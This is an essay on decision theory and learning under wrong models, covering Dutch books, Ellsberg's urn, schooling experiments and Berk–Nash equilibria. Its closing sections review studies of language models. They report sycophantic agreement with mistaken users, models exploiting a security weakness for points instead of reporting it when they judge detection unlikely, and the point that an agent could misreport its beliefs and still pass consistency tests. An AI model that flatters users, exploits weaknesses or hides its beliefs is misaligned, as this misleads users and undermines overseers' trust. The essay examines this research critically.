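Savage's axioms mostly restrict combinations of preferences. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. She can't be maximizing expected utility, because coffee would need a higher utility than tea, tea a higher utility than milk, and milk a higher utility than coffee, which is impossible. Unusual beliefs can't explain her preferences, because she knows what is in each cup. If she starts with milk and will pay a cent for any swap she prefers, we can sell her tea, then coffee, then milk, which leaves her with the drink she started with and three cents less.

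A defender could reply that "coffee instead of tea" and "coffee instead of milk" are different consequences, so her preferences aren't circular. Such distinctions are sometimes reasonable. A polite guest may refuse the last slice of cake but take an identical slice from a full plate. But if we draw a new distinction every time someone seems inconsistent, we are again just assigning a utility of 1 to whatever they did.

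Even a single choice can conflict with the theory if we know what the agent wants. In the omelette example, washing the saucer reduced the cook's utility by one unit. If it reduced it by four, using the saucer would be worth 6 with a good egg and 4 with a rotten one, while throwing the egg away would still be worth 6 and 8. No credence about the egg would then make the saucer the best act, so a cook with these utilities who used it would be making a mistake.

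The theory also excludes incoherent credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. If credences are the prices at which the agent will buy bets that pay $1, the agent will pay 51 cents to bet on the statement and 51 cents to bet against it. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the agent pays $1.02 to get $1 back. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent accepts but that together must lose money whatever happens.

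The cook whose credence in "rotten" is 0.05 will pay 95 cents for a bet that pays $1 if an egg is good. If 40 in 100 eggs in the batch are rotten, the bet is worth 60 cents on average, so the cook loses an average of 35 cents per egg. But the cook gains 5 cents whenever an egg is good, so this isn't a Dutch book. A bookmaker has to know something about the eggs to profit from this cook, but can profit from the agent with two credences of 0.51 just by noticing that they add up to more than 1.

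Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, makes the comparison with logic exact by defining an agent as incoherent if and only if they would accept as fair a set of bets that would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Suppose the man at the bar has a credence of 0.6 that his glass holds only gin and 0.6 that it holds only petrol. He will pay $1.20 for two bets that each pay $1, and since gin isn't petrol, he can win at most one of them. But if "gin" and "petrol" were two names for the same liquid, he could win both. So although he is bound to lose money, these bets don't show that he is incoherent by Mahtani's definition, because his mistake is about gin and petrol rather than logic.

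Dutch books therefore detect credences that don't fit together, but not credences that are false. This is the right result for a belief-relative standard. It means the standard excludes some sets of credences, although the Tuesday cook still passes.

### Bets that fit more than one belief

The Dutch book argument treats the price that someone will pay for a bet as a measure of their credence. Suppose Nora doesn't mind whether or not she pays $50 for a ticket that is worth $100 if some event E happens and nothing otherwise. If she buys it, she gains $50 if E happens and loses $50 if it doesn't. There are at least two explanations of her indifference:

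- Her credence in E is 1/2, and a dollar is worth the same to her either way.
- Her credence in E is 1/3, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if E happens. The possible gain is then worth 1/3 × 2 × 50 = 33.3, and the possible loss costs 2/3 × 50 = 33.3.

Offering Nora more bets on E won't distinguish the two explanations, because every ticket's expected utility is 4/3 as large on the second as on the first, so both rank the tickets in the same order. A credence of 0.8 would fit her choices just as well if a dollar were worth only a quarter as much to her when E happens. A Dutch book can't distinguish the explanations either. On any of them, Nora would also pay $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if E *doesn't* happen, so her two prices add up to the $100 that the pair is certain to pay.

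This is the same freedom that made the two cooks indistinguishable when one of them cared less about breakfast if an egg was rotten. Economists call it *state-dependent utility*. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) gives an example. You want to know who will win an election in a remote country, so you consult a local expert. She believes a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she had won. She therefore won't bet on him, and if you go by her bets, you will expect him to lose.

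Some kinds of state-dependent utility do show up in an agent's choices. Baccelli returns to the man whose wife is gravely ill, and supposes that he would become more cautious if she died. For him, x dollars have a utility of x if she recovers and √x if she dies. He can choose between two bets for the same prize. He wins the first if she dies, and the second if she recovers *and* a draw with a one-in-five chance comes up. He gives her an even chance of recovery, so he thinks he has a 50% chance of winning the first bet and a 10% chance of winning the second.

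| Prize | Expected utility of betting on her death | Expected utility of betting on recovery and the draw |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |
| $9 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 |

The husband prefers to bet on the less likely event when $100 is at stake and on the more likely one when $9 is at stake. This violates Savage's requirement that such choices not depend on the prize. An observer could tell from his bets, but not from Nora's, that something was wrong, but the violation does not show that he is irrational. As Baccelli says, the requirement serves to make bets a reliable measure of belief, and nobody has a duty to be equally cautious in every circumstance.

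Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we could ask Nora to imagine that the probability of E is 1/2 and say whether she would rather have $10 if E happens or $20 if it doesn't. If she were indifferent, a dollar would have to be worth twice as much to her if E happens, and her actual bets would then imply a credence of 1/3. Whether such a method guarantees a unique credence depends on its details. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms for state-dependent preferences, and only one guarantees uniqueness. The other relies on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily.

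Nora's answer about an imaginary probability isn't a choice, and an observer who relies on it might as well ask her how likely she thinks E is. Economists have usually preferred bets, partly because bets are supposed to reveal the beliefs people are ready to act on. It seems sensible to collect both kinds of evidence and check whether they agree.

Without such evidence, we have to judge by plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* suggests that the credences and utilities in a representation theorem are usually the best explanation of the agent's preferences. This is convincing if E is the draw of a red ball from an urn, because few people care about the colour of a ball, but it is much less convincing in the case of the expert and her election.

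### Ellsberg's urn

Experiments with urns therefore seem a good way to test expected utility. The best known is a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. You will draw one ball. You choose between bets A and B, then between C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
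| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people find it natural to choose A, because they know how many balls are red, and D, because they know that 60 balls are green or blue. But no credences make both choices maximize expected utility. Preferring A to B means thinking red more likely than green. C and D both pay $100 on a blue ball, so preferring D to C means thinking green more likely than red. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on blue.

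State-dependent utility can't explain this pattern. If $100 were worth more to you when the ball was green, that would favour B as well as D. So this pair of choices seems to refute the theory even if we allow beliefs and tastes to vary a great deal.

Schipper shows that the refutation depends on the table. The three columns assume that people fully believe what the experimenter tells them, and it is hardly absurd to have a slight doubt. If we list every combination of results for the four bets, there are 2⁴ = 16 states. In one of them, A and D pay $100 while B and C pay nothing. Suppose a participant's credences are as if the urn held 30 red balls, 30 green, 30 blue and a single brown ball that stands for this odd state. The brown ball adds one winning ball to A and one to D:

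| Bet | Winning balls out of 91 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | $34.07 |
| B | 30 | $32.97 |
| C | 60 | $65.93 |
| D | 61 | $67.03 |

The participant should now choose A and D. As long as red and green are equally likely, any credence in the odd state above zero, however small, breaks the ties between A and B and between C and D.

The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is less flexible than it looks. If red and green are not equally likely, the credence in the odd state has to be greater than the difference between them. The explanation also limits how strongly people can prefer A and D. In the example, each is worth only $1.10 more than its rival. Suppose someone would pay $10 to exchange B for A, and another $10 to exchange C for D. If they care only about average winnings, their credence that the experimenter has misdescribed the bets must be at least 0.1. That is a serious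 suspicion, and the experimenter could ask about it or try to remove it by letting people inspect the urn. (Many theorists accept the choices as they stand and prefer decision criteria that allow for ambiguity.)

### Telling schoolboys what school pays

Independent evidence about beliefs can also help explain choices outside the laboratory. Suppose a 14-year-old boy leaves school. He may think that staying on wouldn't raise his wages, he may want money now, or he may simply hate school, and his choice alone doesn't show which. But if he left because of his belief about wages, changing that belief beforehand should have made him more likely to stay.

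Jensen, in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*, tried this in the Dominican Republic, where most pupils left school after eighth grade, the last compulsory year. In 2001, Jensen's team interviewed 2,250 eighth-grade boys, 15 from each of 150 schools. They asked each boy what he expected to earn at age 30 to 40 if he stopped after primary school, and what he expected if he finished secondary school. The researchers had already surveyed households to learn what men of that age actually earned.

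| Monthly earnings in Dominican pesos | Measured among men | Boys' average expectation for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Primary school only | 3,180 | 3,516 |
| Secondary school only | 4,479 | 3,845 |
| Difference | 1,299 | 329 |

The boys expected only about a quarter of the measured difference, and 42% expected no difference. Jensen calculated that, by the average boy's own estimates and at a discount rate of 5% a year, leaving school was more profitable than staying, even if secondary school had no direct costs.

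At a randomly chosen half of the schools, interviewers ended by reading out the measured averages and repeating the main figures. Four to six months later, the boys at these schools expected a difference of 765 pesos, compared with 418 for the others. After adjusting for the boys' initial expectations, Jensen estimated that the information raised the perceived difference by 366 pesos. Over the next four years, the informed boys completed about 0.2 more years of school. They were also slightly more likely to return to school the next autumn (59% against 55%), though this result was only marginally significant. Slightly more of them finished secondary school (32% against 30%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

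This is good evidence that beliefs about consequences affect choices, because the information was assigned at random. The belief-relative account's prediction could also have failed. If the boys had come to expect more from school and then left earlier, the account would have been much harder to defend.

The experiment doesn't show that the boys maximized expected utility. Jensen asked for a single estimate of earnings at each level of schooling, not for probabilities, and didn't measure how much the boys cared about future wages. Expectations rose about as much among boys from the poorer half of households as among the others, but schooling rose by 0.33 years in the better-off half and hardly changed in the poorer half. Jensen explains this by saying that poor families couldn't afford school, however much it would raise later earnings. This is plausible, and Jensen had expected poverty to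 limit the effect, but he hadn't designed the experiment to test it. The poorer boys had also started out expecting school to raise their earnings by less, so the same increase may have persuaded fewer of them that it was worthwhile.

It is also uncertain whether the information worked by changing expected wages. The interviewers might have encouraged the boys in other ways, or the figures might have made the boys more confident in estimates they already had. To check, Jensen looked at boys whose perceived difference had risen by less than 1,000 pesos and found only a small effect on schooling, 0.13 years. But this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the full effect.

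J-PAL LAC's *Learning the Value of Education in the Dominican Republic* describes a much larger follow-up in which pupils at hundreds of randomly chosen schools watched soap-opera videos about education. One version gave average wages at each level of schooling, while the other said only that more education leads to higher pay. Neither had a detectable effect on dropout in the first few months, but a year later the first had reduced it by about 2.8 percentage points and the second by about 2.6. This suggests that the exact figures weren't essential, though it doesn't refute Jensen's explanation, since both versions may have raised expectations.

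A trial in Peru is harder to interpret. Gallego, Molina and Neilson (2025), in *Lights, camera, school*, studied phone calls that encouraged families to watch a similar series on television during the COVID-19 pandemic. The trial covered about 80,000 families, and the calls reduced dropout by about 0.6 percentage points, from 10.2%. The researchers think the series caused the reduction, not the calls themselves, but they had no data on which families watched it, and its ratings were very low. For a theory about beliefs, this is weaker evidence than Jensen's study, which measured what the boys expected before and after.

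### Stated probabilities and decisions in language models

Jensen had to take the boys' word for what they believed. Yamin and colleagues developed a way to check such reports against decisions and applied it to language models. A researcher can ask a model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that the first answer can't influence the second. This is hard to do with people, who remember their earlier answers.

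The study tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, and two sets of children's cases, involving fever and crying. Given a patient's details, a model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, it decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers used 200 cases for each task and repeated the questions five times.

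The first of two tests was whether the stated probability contains all the relevant information the model uses to decide. Suppose a model gives each of 30 patients a 30% probability of having a condition. It diagnoses 10 of them, of whom 5 are ill, and rules out the condition in the other 20, of whom 4 are ill. In total, 9 of the 30 are ill, so 30% is accurate for the group. But the model's decisions separate patients with a 50% risk from patients with a 20% risk, so it must have used information that its stated probability left out.

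Second, the researchers tested whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards decisions that are more valuable if the patient is ill. They looked for any utilities that would make the pattern consistent, rather than assuming particular ones.

| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from also knowing the decision | Tasks in which decisions clearly moved with stated probability |
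|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |

In a sensitive statistical test, decisions contained extra information in all 16 combinations of model and task, though often only a little. For GPT-5 on diabetes, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by less than 1%, while the average reduction for heart disease across all the models was 16%. The second test showed only one clear violation, by Llama on the fever cases. The other results without a clear upward movement were consistent with decisions that didn't move against the stated probability.

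Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness in its choices. The proof requires utility to depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, which rules out utility functions that assign a high value to whatever the agent does in response to the evidence. With this restriction, an observer can check whether behaviour is consistent with the stated beliefs without knowing what the agent wants.

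A model can fail the tests without hiding anything. If its stated probability varies from one conversation to the next, its decisions could contain information that the stated probability lacks, just because each statement is an imprecise report. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds the belief it states, because, as Yamin and colleagues warn, a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

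They also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient belonging to either of two groups, and gives a risk of 30% for one group and 20% for the other, it should give the patient a risk of 25%. The models usually departed from this rule by more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this one.

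None of the three tests requires the probabilities to be accurate. A model that always output half the correct probability of illness, and decided accordingly, could pass all three and still send sick patients home.

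## Choosing and learning with a wrong model

Whether experience corrects a wrong probability depends on which possibilities the agent started with. Suppose the cook's credence in "rotten" is 0.05, but 40 in 100 eggs in the batch are bad. If the cook started with suitable possibilities, he should learn this as he breaks more eggs and start using the saucer.

Suppose Carla thinks the batch's rate of rotten eggs is either 2 in 100 or 8 in 100, with equal probability. Dina gives a credence of 0.001 to a rate of 40 in 100 and splits the rest equally between Carla's two rates. Each has a credence of about 0.05 that the next egg is rotten, so each uses the bowl. They then open 30 eggs and find 12 rotten ones. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies her credence in every rate by the probability of that result given the rate, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Dina's credence in 40 in 100 rises above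 0.99, and she switches to the saucer. Carla becomes almost certain that the rate is 8 in 100. At that rate the bowl is still the best act, so she keeps using it however many rotten eggs she finds, and gives up an average of 2.2 units per omelette.

Evidence could correct Dina's poor credence, but Carla has a *misspecified model*, a set of hypotheses that does not contain the true one. Bayes' rule updates a credence by multiplying it, so her credence of zero in the true rate stays at zero however many rotten eggs she finds. A real cook would probably start to doubt the whole model, though not by applying Bayes' rule alone. Both cooks maximize expected utility by their own credences throughout.

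### The least bad hypothesis

To work out where someone like Carla ends up, we need to measure how badly each hypothesis predicts the data. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the same number that helped to decide which of Blume and Easley's traders survived. If q(o) is the true probability of a result o and h(o) is its probability under the hypothesis h, then

K(h) = Σₒ q(o) · ln(q(o) / h(o))

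K is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each possible result's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. K is zero if the hypothesis gives every result its true probability, and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis assigns zero probability to a result that can happen.

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk worked out what Bayesian learners with misspecified models come to believe. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo 2026) gives a modern version of his theorem. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one true distribution, and the agent's prior doesn't rule out any hypothesis in its model. Under some technical conditions, the agent's credence concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence, and its credence in any group of clearly worse hypotheses shrinks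 exponentially as observations accumulate. If the model contains the true distribution, that distribution has a divergence of zero and the agent learns it. Otherwise, if a single hypothesis fits best, the agent becomes certain of that hypothesis even though it is false.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and an agent who considers only four possible chances of heads.

| Chance of heads in the agent's model | KL divergence from the true chance of 0.5 |
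|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

The agent settles on 0.6. If it starts with equal credences and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, its credence in 0.6 rises above 0.998. It would then pay 55 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and would lose an average of 5 cents per bet for as long as anyone offered them.

Now suppose the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75. These are equally far from the truth, and its belief never settles. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. Five more heads than tails gives odds of 243 to 1. With a fair coin, each side eventually leads by any given margin, and this happens repeatedly. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain that the coin favours heads, later becomes nearly certain that it favours tails, and keeps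 switching forever. More data don't reduce its confidence. After 10,000 tosses, one side is typically ahead by dozens, so almost all the time the agent is nearly certain of a bias the coin doesn't have.

### Acts that determine the evidence

The coin produces the same data whatever the agent believes about it. In most choices, though, the agent's beliefs affect its actions, which affect the data it sees. A cook who throws away every egg without cracking it never learns how many were good, and so never finds out whether throwing them away was a mistake.

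Write q(o | a) for the true probability of consequence o after act a, h(o | a) for its probability under hypothesis h, and K(h, a) for the KL divergence between them. Let EUₕ(a) be the act's expected utility if h is true. An act a is a *self-confirming equilibrium* if the agent could have credences P over its hypotheses that meet two conditions:

1. Σₕ P(h) · EUₕ(a) ≥ Σₕ P(h) · EUₕ(b) for every available act b.
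2. K(h, a) = 0 for every h with P(h) > 0.

In such an equilibrium, the act is best by the agent's credences, and every hypothesis the agent takes seriously correctly predicts what the act leads to. The hypotheses can be completely wrong about acts the agent never performs. Hayek's brickmaker, who never discovers the better clay under the next field, may be in this position. His model need not be misspecified, because he might have considered better clay possible but too unlikely to be worth digging for.

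A *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, keeps the first condition and relaxes the second:

K(h, a) ≤ K(h′, a) for every h with P(h) > 0 and every h′ in the agent's model.

Now the hypotheses the agent believes need only fit the data as well as any others it can consider. For example, when Carla uses the bowl, her favourite hypothesis predicts 8 rotten eggs in 100 and she finds 40, but her only other hypothesis fits the data even worse. If an agent alternates between acts, we average K over the acts, weighting each act by how often the agent performs it.

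Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a Bayesian agent faces the same problem repeatedly and its choices converge on one act, that act is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The choices may not converge, as in an example that goes back to Nyarko (1991). A seller can charge $2 or $10. The seller knows that average sales equal A − B × price, but thinks that A is between 33 and 40 and B is between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4.

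| Average revenue | Price of $2 | Price of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| True | $68 | $20 |
| Expected after always charging $2 | $68 | $100 |
| Expected after always charging $10 | $54 to $60 | $20 |

A seller who has always charged $2 underestimates how sharply sales would fall at a higher price and switches to $10, while one who has always charged $10 correctly concludes that $2 would be better. Neither price is an equilibrium, so the seller never stops switching. The only Berk–Nash equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges $10 once in every 36 periods and expects $66.67 from either price. If the frequencies of the two prices converge, they converge to this mixture. A seller whose model included the true demand line would end up charging $2 every time.

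### How learning can make choices worse

Carla at least does no worse as she learns, but *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes an agent whose performance falls as it learns. The agent is sure that it is more able than it really is, and it uses its results to learn about something else that matters, such as the quality of its colleagues.

Here is a simplified version with numbers. A manager's projects produce, on average,

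a + t − c × |e − t|

where a is the manager's ability, t is the quality of his team, e is how much he delegates, and c is the cost of each unit by which he delegates too much or too little. His ability is 10, but he is certain that it is 12. The team's quality is also 10, and c is 0.5.

Suppose he correctly estimates his team's quality at 10 and delegates 10. He expects an output of 22 and gets 20. Since he has no doubts about himself, he blames the team and lowers his estimate of its quality to 8.67, which would explain the result because 12 + 8.67 − 0.5 × 1.33 = 20. He then delegates only 8.67, which is too little for a team this good, and output falls to 19.33. To explain that, he lowers his estimate to 7.78 and delegates even less. His estimate stops falling at 6, because he then expects 12 + 6 = 18 and gets 20 − 0.5 × 4 = 18. If he had been unable to change how much he delegated, his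 estimate would have stopped at 8.67 and output would have stayed at 20.

This manager judges by his latest results, while a Bayesian would also weigh earlier ones. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth production functions, a Bayesian's beliefs also converge to the point where expected output matches actual output.

The manager ends up further from the correct level of delegation when delegating correctly matters more. If he overestimates his ability by Δ, his error about the team grows to Δ/(1 − c). An underconfident manager's error is only Δ/(1 + c). When an underconfident manager gets better results than he expected, he concludes that the team is excellent and delegates too much. This lowers output, which partly corrects his opinion of the team.

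| Manager's belief about his ability | Final belief about the team (c = 0.5) | Output lost | Final belief about the team (c = 0.8) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (too high by 2) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 (too low by 2) | 11.3 | 0.7 | 11.1 | 0.9 |

Overconfidence is sometimes harmless. Suppose the manager chooses only how hard to work, and output depends on his effort and the team's total ability, including his own. If he overestimates his own ability by 2, he will come to underestimate the others' by 2, so his estimate of the total will be correct and he will choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that long-run behaviour is optimal whenever ability and the unknown quantity affect output only through a combination like this total, and in a sense only then.

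In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) tested for this pattern in a laboratory and found that overconfident participants repeatedly chose badly, misread the results, and formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about the quantity they were trying to learn.

### Cobras and sunrises

The overconfident manager ends up with a theory that predicts his output exactly, so he is in a self-confirming equilibrium even though his model rules out the truth about his own ability. Some people who act on a wrong model are instead surprised immediately. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) contrasts two stories to show the difference.

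The first is a well-known story, possibly a legend, from British India. A governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting people to hunt them, but people breed them to collect it. Some of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, doing nothing has a utility of −2. The governor expects the bounty to raise this to −1 by removing the snakes at a modest cost, but the actual utility is −5.

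In the second story, an invented tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because they believe their god would not let the sun rise without it. They have never missed a day. They expect a utility of 9 with the ritual and 0 without it, and every morning they get the 9 they expected.

The governor and the tribe both choose the best act according to their beliefs, and both have a false theory of what causes what. The governor's theory happens to be wrong about the act he chooses, so he finds out as soon as he does it. The tribe's theory is wrong only about the act the tribe rejects, so following the theory doesn't reveal the error. The size or absurdity of an error doesn't determine whether the agent will discover it.

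The governor also cannot use Bayes' rule to learn from his discovery, because his model gave an increase in cobras zero probability and the rule is undefined for such events. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agents a further set of credences to use after evidence they had considered impossible. The governor withdraws the bounty because his further credences favour the true theory, but the example does not explain how he came to have credences that do so.

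Since the tribe are certain, they also see no point in experimenting. Even a slight doubt could change this. Suppose a sunrise adds 10 units of utility and the ritual takes away 1, as the figures above allow, and that a dark day would do no lasting harm. A member of the tribe with a credence of 0.01 that the sun would rise anyway could skip the ritual once to find out. The expected loss is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. If the sun rose, the tribe could drop the ritual and gain 1 unit a day, so the expected gain over 1,000 days is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. The doubter should therefore skip the ritual, and would learn the truth that morning. Thinking a hypothesis very unlikely can thus lead to a very different choice from leaving it out.

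Judging by evidence instead of belief would help with Carla, whose 12 rotten eggs out of 30 clearly support a rate above 8 in 100. It would help less with the tribe, because the true theory and the false one both predict that the sun will rise after every ritual, as it has, so the tribe's observations do not favour either. Anyone who calls the ritual irrational by the evidence-relative standard has to argue that the tribe's theory was implausible to begin with.

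An agent can keep making errors forever without being worse off. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent can choose left or right and is sure that one succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it sees a success rate of 50% and concludes that left must be the better option. It then tries left for a while and reaches the opposite conclusion. The agent keeps switching forever but loses nothing, because the two options are equally good.

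### What people learn from feedback

The theory assumes that agents find whichever hypothesis in their model best fits everything they have seen. People may not look at their data that carefully.

Suppose 15 out of 100 projects are good, and a test gives the right answer about a project 80% of the time. Of the 100 projects, 12 good ones and 17 bad ones would test positive, so a project that tests positive has a 12/29 chance of being good, or about 41%. Many people say 80% because they ignore how rare good projects are, an error called *base-rate neglect*.

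Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether experience corrects this error. Participants in the laboratory repeatedly faced an updating problem of this type and received feedback. They played 200 rounds, according to the 2020 version of the paper. With the figures above, about 58 of those rounds would give positive tests, only about 24 of them for good projects. Most participants in the main group began by neglecting the base rate, and they learned slowly and only partially. A control group faced a version that didn't lend itself to base-rate neglect but offered similar opportunities to learn from feedback, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wrong mental model from the general difficulty of learning.

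Esponda and colleagues favour the explanation that a wrong mental model makes people confident in their first answers, so they pay less attention to the feedback. A further treatment supports this. When they summarized the feedback so far for participants, the participants' beliefs became much more accurate and the base-rate neglect disappeared, even though the raw results had contained the same information.

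Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein found something similar outside the laboratory in *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), a study of seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers grow seaweed from cuttings called pods. Pod size affects the harvest, but most farmers paid no attention to it and could not say how large their own pods were. The researchers ran trials on farmers' own plots to find out which sizes worked best. The farmers took part in the trials and had access to the results, but they did not change their methods until the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the relationship between pod size and income.

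These studies are good evidence that wrong models can survive much contrary experience, but they fit Berk's theorem only loosely. A summary of her rotten eggs would not change Carla's mind, because she has already taken every one of them into account and her model contains no hypothesis that fits them better. The participants and the farmers could accept the right answer once somebody drew their attention to it, and they seem to have missed it because they were not looking for it. Their case is more encouraging than Carla's, since a clear summary is much easier to provide than a new set of hypotheses.

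But the improvement may not last when the problem changes. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, studied a simpler principle, that a positive signal should raise one's estimate and a negative signal should lower it. Most participants broke it at first and learned to follow it from feedback. When the numbers in the problem then changed, only half of those who had learned the principle kept following it.

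### Six language models and two theorems

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Esponda and Pouzo's theory to language models, including to their *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They suppose that a model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and that it aims for the user's approval. The model assumes that agreeing wins approval with some probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a user who likes both responses, or neither.

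If the agent agrees a fraction s of the time, and the true approval rates are p for agreeing and r for correcting, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − r)

The agent prefers agreeing if its estimate of θ is above 0.5. Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees will estimate θ at 0.6 and infer that users would approve of only 40% of corrections. It will therefore keep agreeing, although correcting would be much better. An agent that always corrects will estimate θ at 0.1 and keep correcting.

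| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with the single-number model | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | May get stuck on either | Corrects |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Keeps switching | Corrects |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Agrees | Agrees |

Xu and colleagues prove that correcting is the only behaviour that can persist for this agent exactly when correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins it less than half the time. The proof is sound, but it is about an agent with this particular model. Whether it applies to language models is an empirical question.

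To find out, they tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini-2.5 (Flash), GPT-4o (mini) and GPT-5 (Nano). They call these six model families, but the models come from four developers, and the last three are smaller, cheaper versions. Each model responded to users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat, by either agreeing with them or correcting them. The prompt instructed it to maximize a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at what had earned points. The researchers tried 100 combinations of approval rates, running each one ten times for 50 steps, and always showed the model its ten latest results.

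The results roughly matched the predictions. All six models mostly corrected the user when only correction was highly rewarded, and mostly agreed when only agreement was. Results varied more when both were highly rewarded, and the models switched most often when both were poorly rewarded. Xu and colleagues conclude that the results confirm their theory and rule out standard equilibrium models.

That conclusion is too strong, because a model that repeated whatever had just earned a point, and switched whenever it earned none, would produce much the same pattern without any beliefs about what users like. If both responses earned a point 20% of the time, it would switch after 80% of its choices. Because of the memory limit, even an agent with a perfectly good model could also get stuck, since after agreeing ten times in a row it no longer has any record of what happened when it corrected someone.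 A more direct test would have been to ask the models to estimate how often the other response would earn a point.

The second experiment was about deception. A model could report a security weakness for a certain 10 points, or exploit it, gaining 100 points if it wasn't caught and losing 100 if it was. Exploiting has the higher expected score if the risk of being caught is below 0.45. By the theorem for this case, an agent whose hypotheses all put the risk below 0.45 will always exploit, and one whose hypotheses all put it above 0.45 will always report, whatever the true risk is. Proving this hardly requires a theory of learning, because an act that has the higher expected score under every hypothesis also has it under any mixture of them.

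The researchers set the true risk at 11 levels from 0 to 1 and used prompts to give the models beliefs about it. When they told a model that it put the risk below 10% and rarely changed its mind, "even after failures", it exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when it was almost certain to be caught. When they told it that the risk was above 90%, it hardly ever exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk. When they told it to use the observed frequency, but never to go below 10% or above 60%, it exploited the weakness less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

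This shows that all six models will act on a belief when told to hold it, and will keep doing so even when results contradict it. It does not show that training gives models such fixed beliefs, or that these beliefs explain deception when they aren't in the prompt. The prompts also changed more than beliefs. The cautious model was told "Safety is your highest priority", which is an instruction about what to value, so its good behaviour may have had little to do with its estimate of the risk.

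To make AI systems safe by design, Xu and colleagues recommend limiting them to beliefs on which unsafe acts never look worthwhile. They describe safety as a property of the agent's beliefs, but their threshold also depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit were worth 10,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to about 0.99. An agent that was sure the risk was 0.9 would then expect 910 points from exploiting the weakness (0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 100) and 10 from reporting it.

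### Which wrong models survive competition

People can also give up a wrong model because they see others doing better with a different one. Blume and Easley's traders competed by betting against each other. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) instead study competition in which successful ways of thinking spread by imitation or inheritance.

In Fudenberg and Lanzani's theory, each generation sees what the previous one did and the results. People fit their own model to these data and choose the act that looks best. Models that lead to acts with higher payoffs then become more common. Fudenberg and Lanzani start with a population that shares one model and is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, then let a few people adopt a broader model with additional hypotheses. The old equilibrium survives if behaviour can return to it when few enough people have adopted the broader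 model.

A self-confirming equilibrium survives every change of this kind, because the old model already predicts the data perfectly and a broader one cannot explain them any better. If a few members of the tribe started to consider that the sun might rise by itself, past sunrises would give them no reason to prefer that theory. The overconfident manager's view of his team survives for the same reason, as long as output is all that anyone observes.

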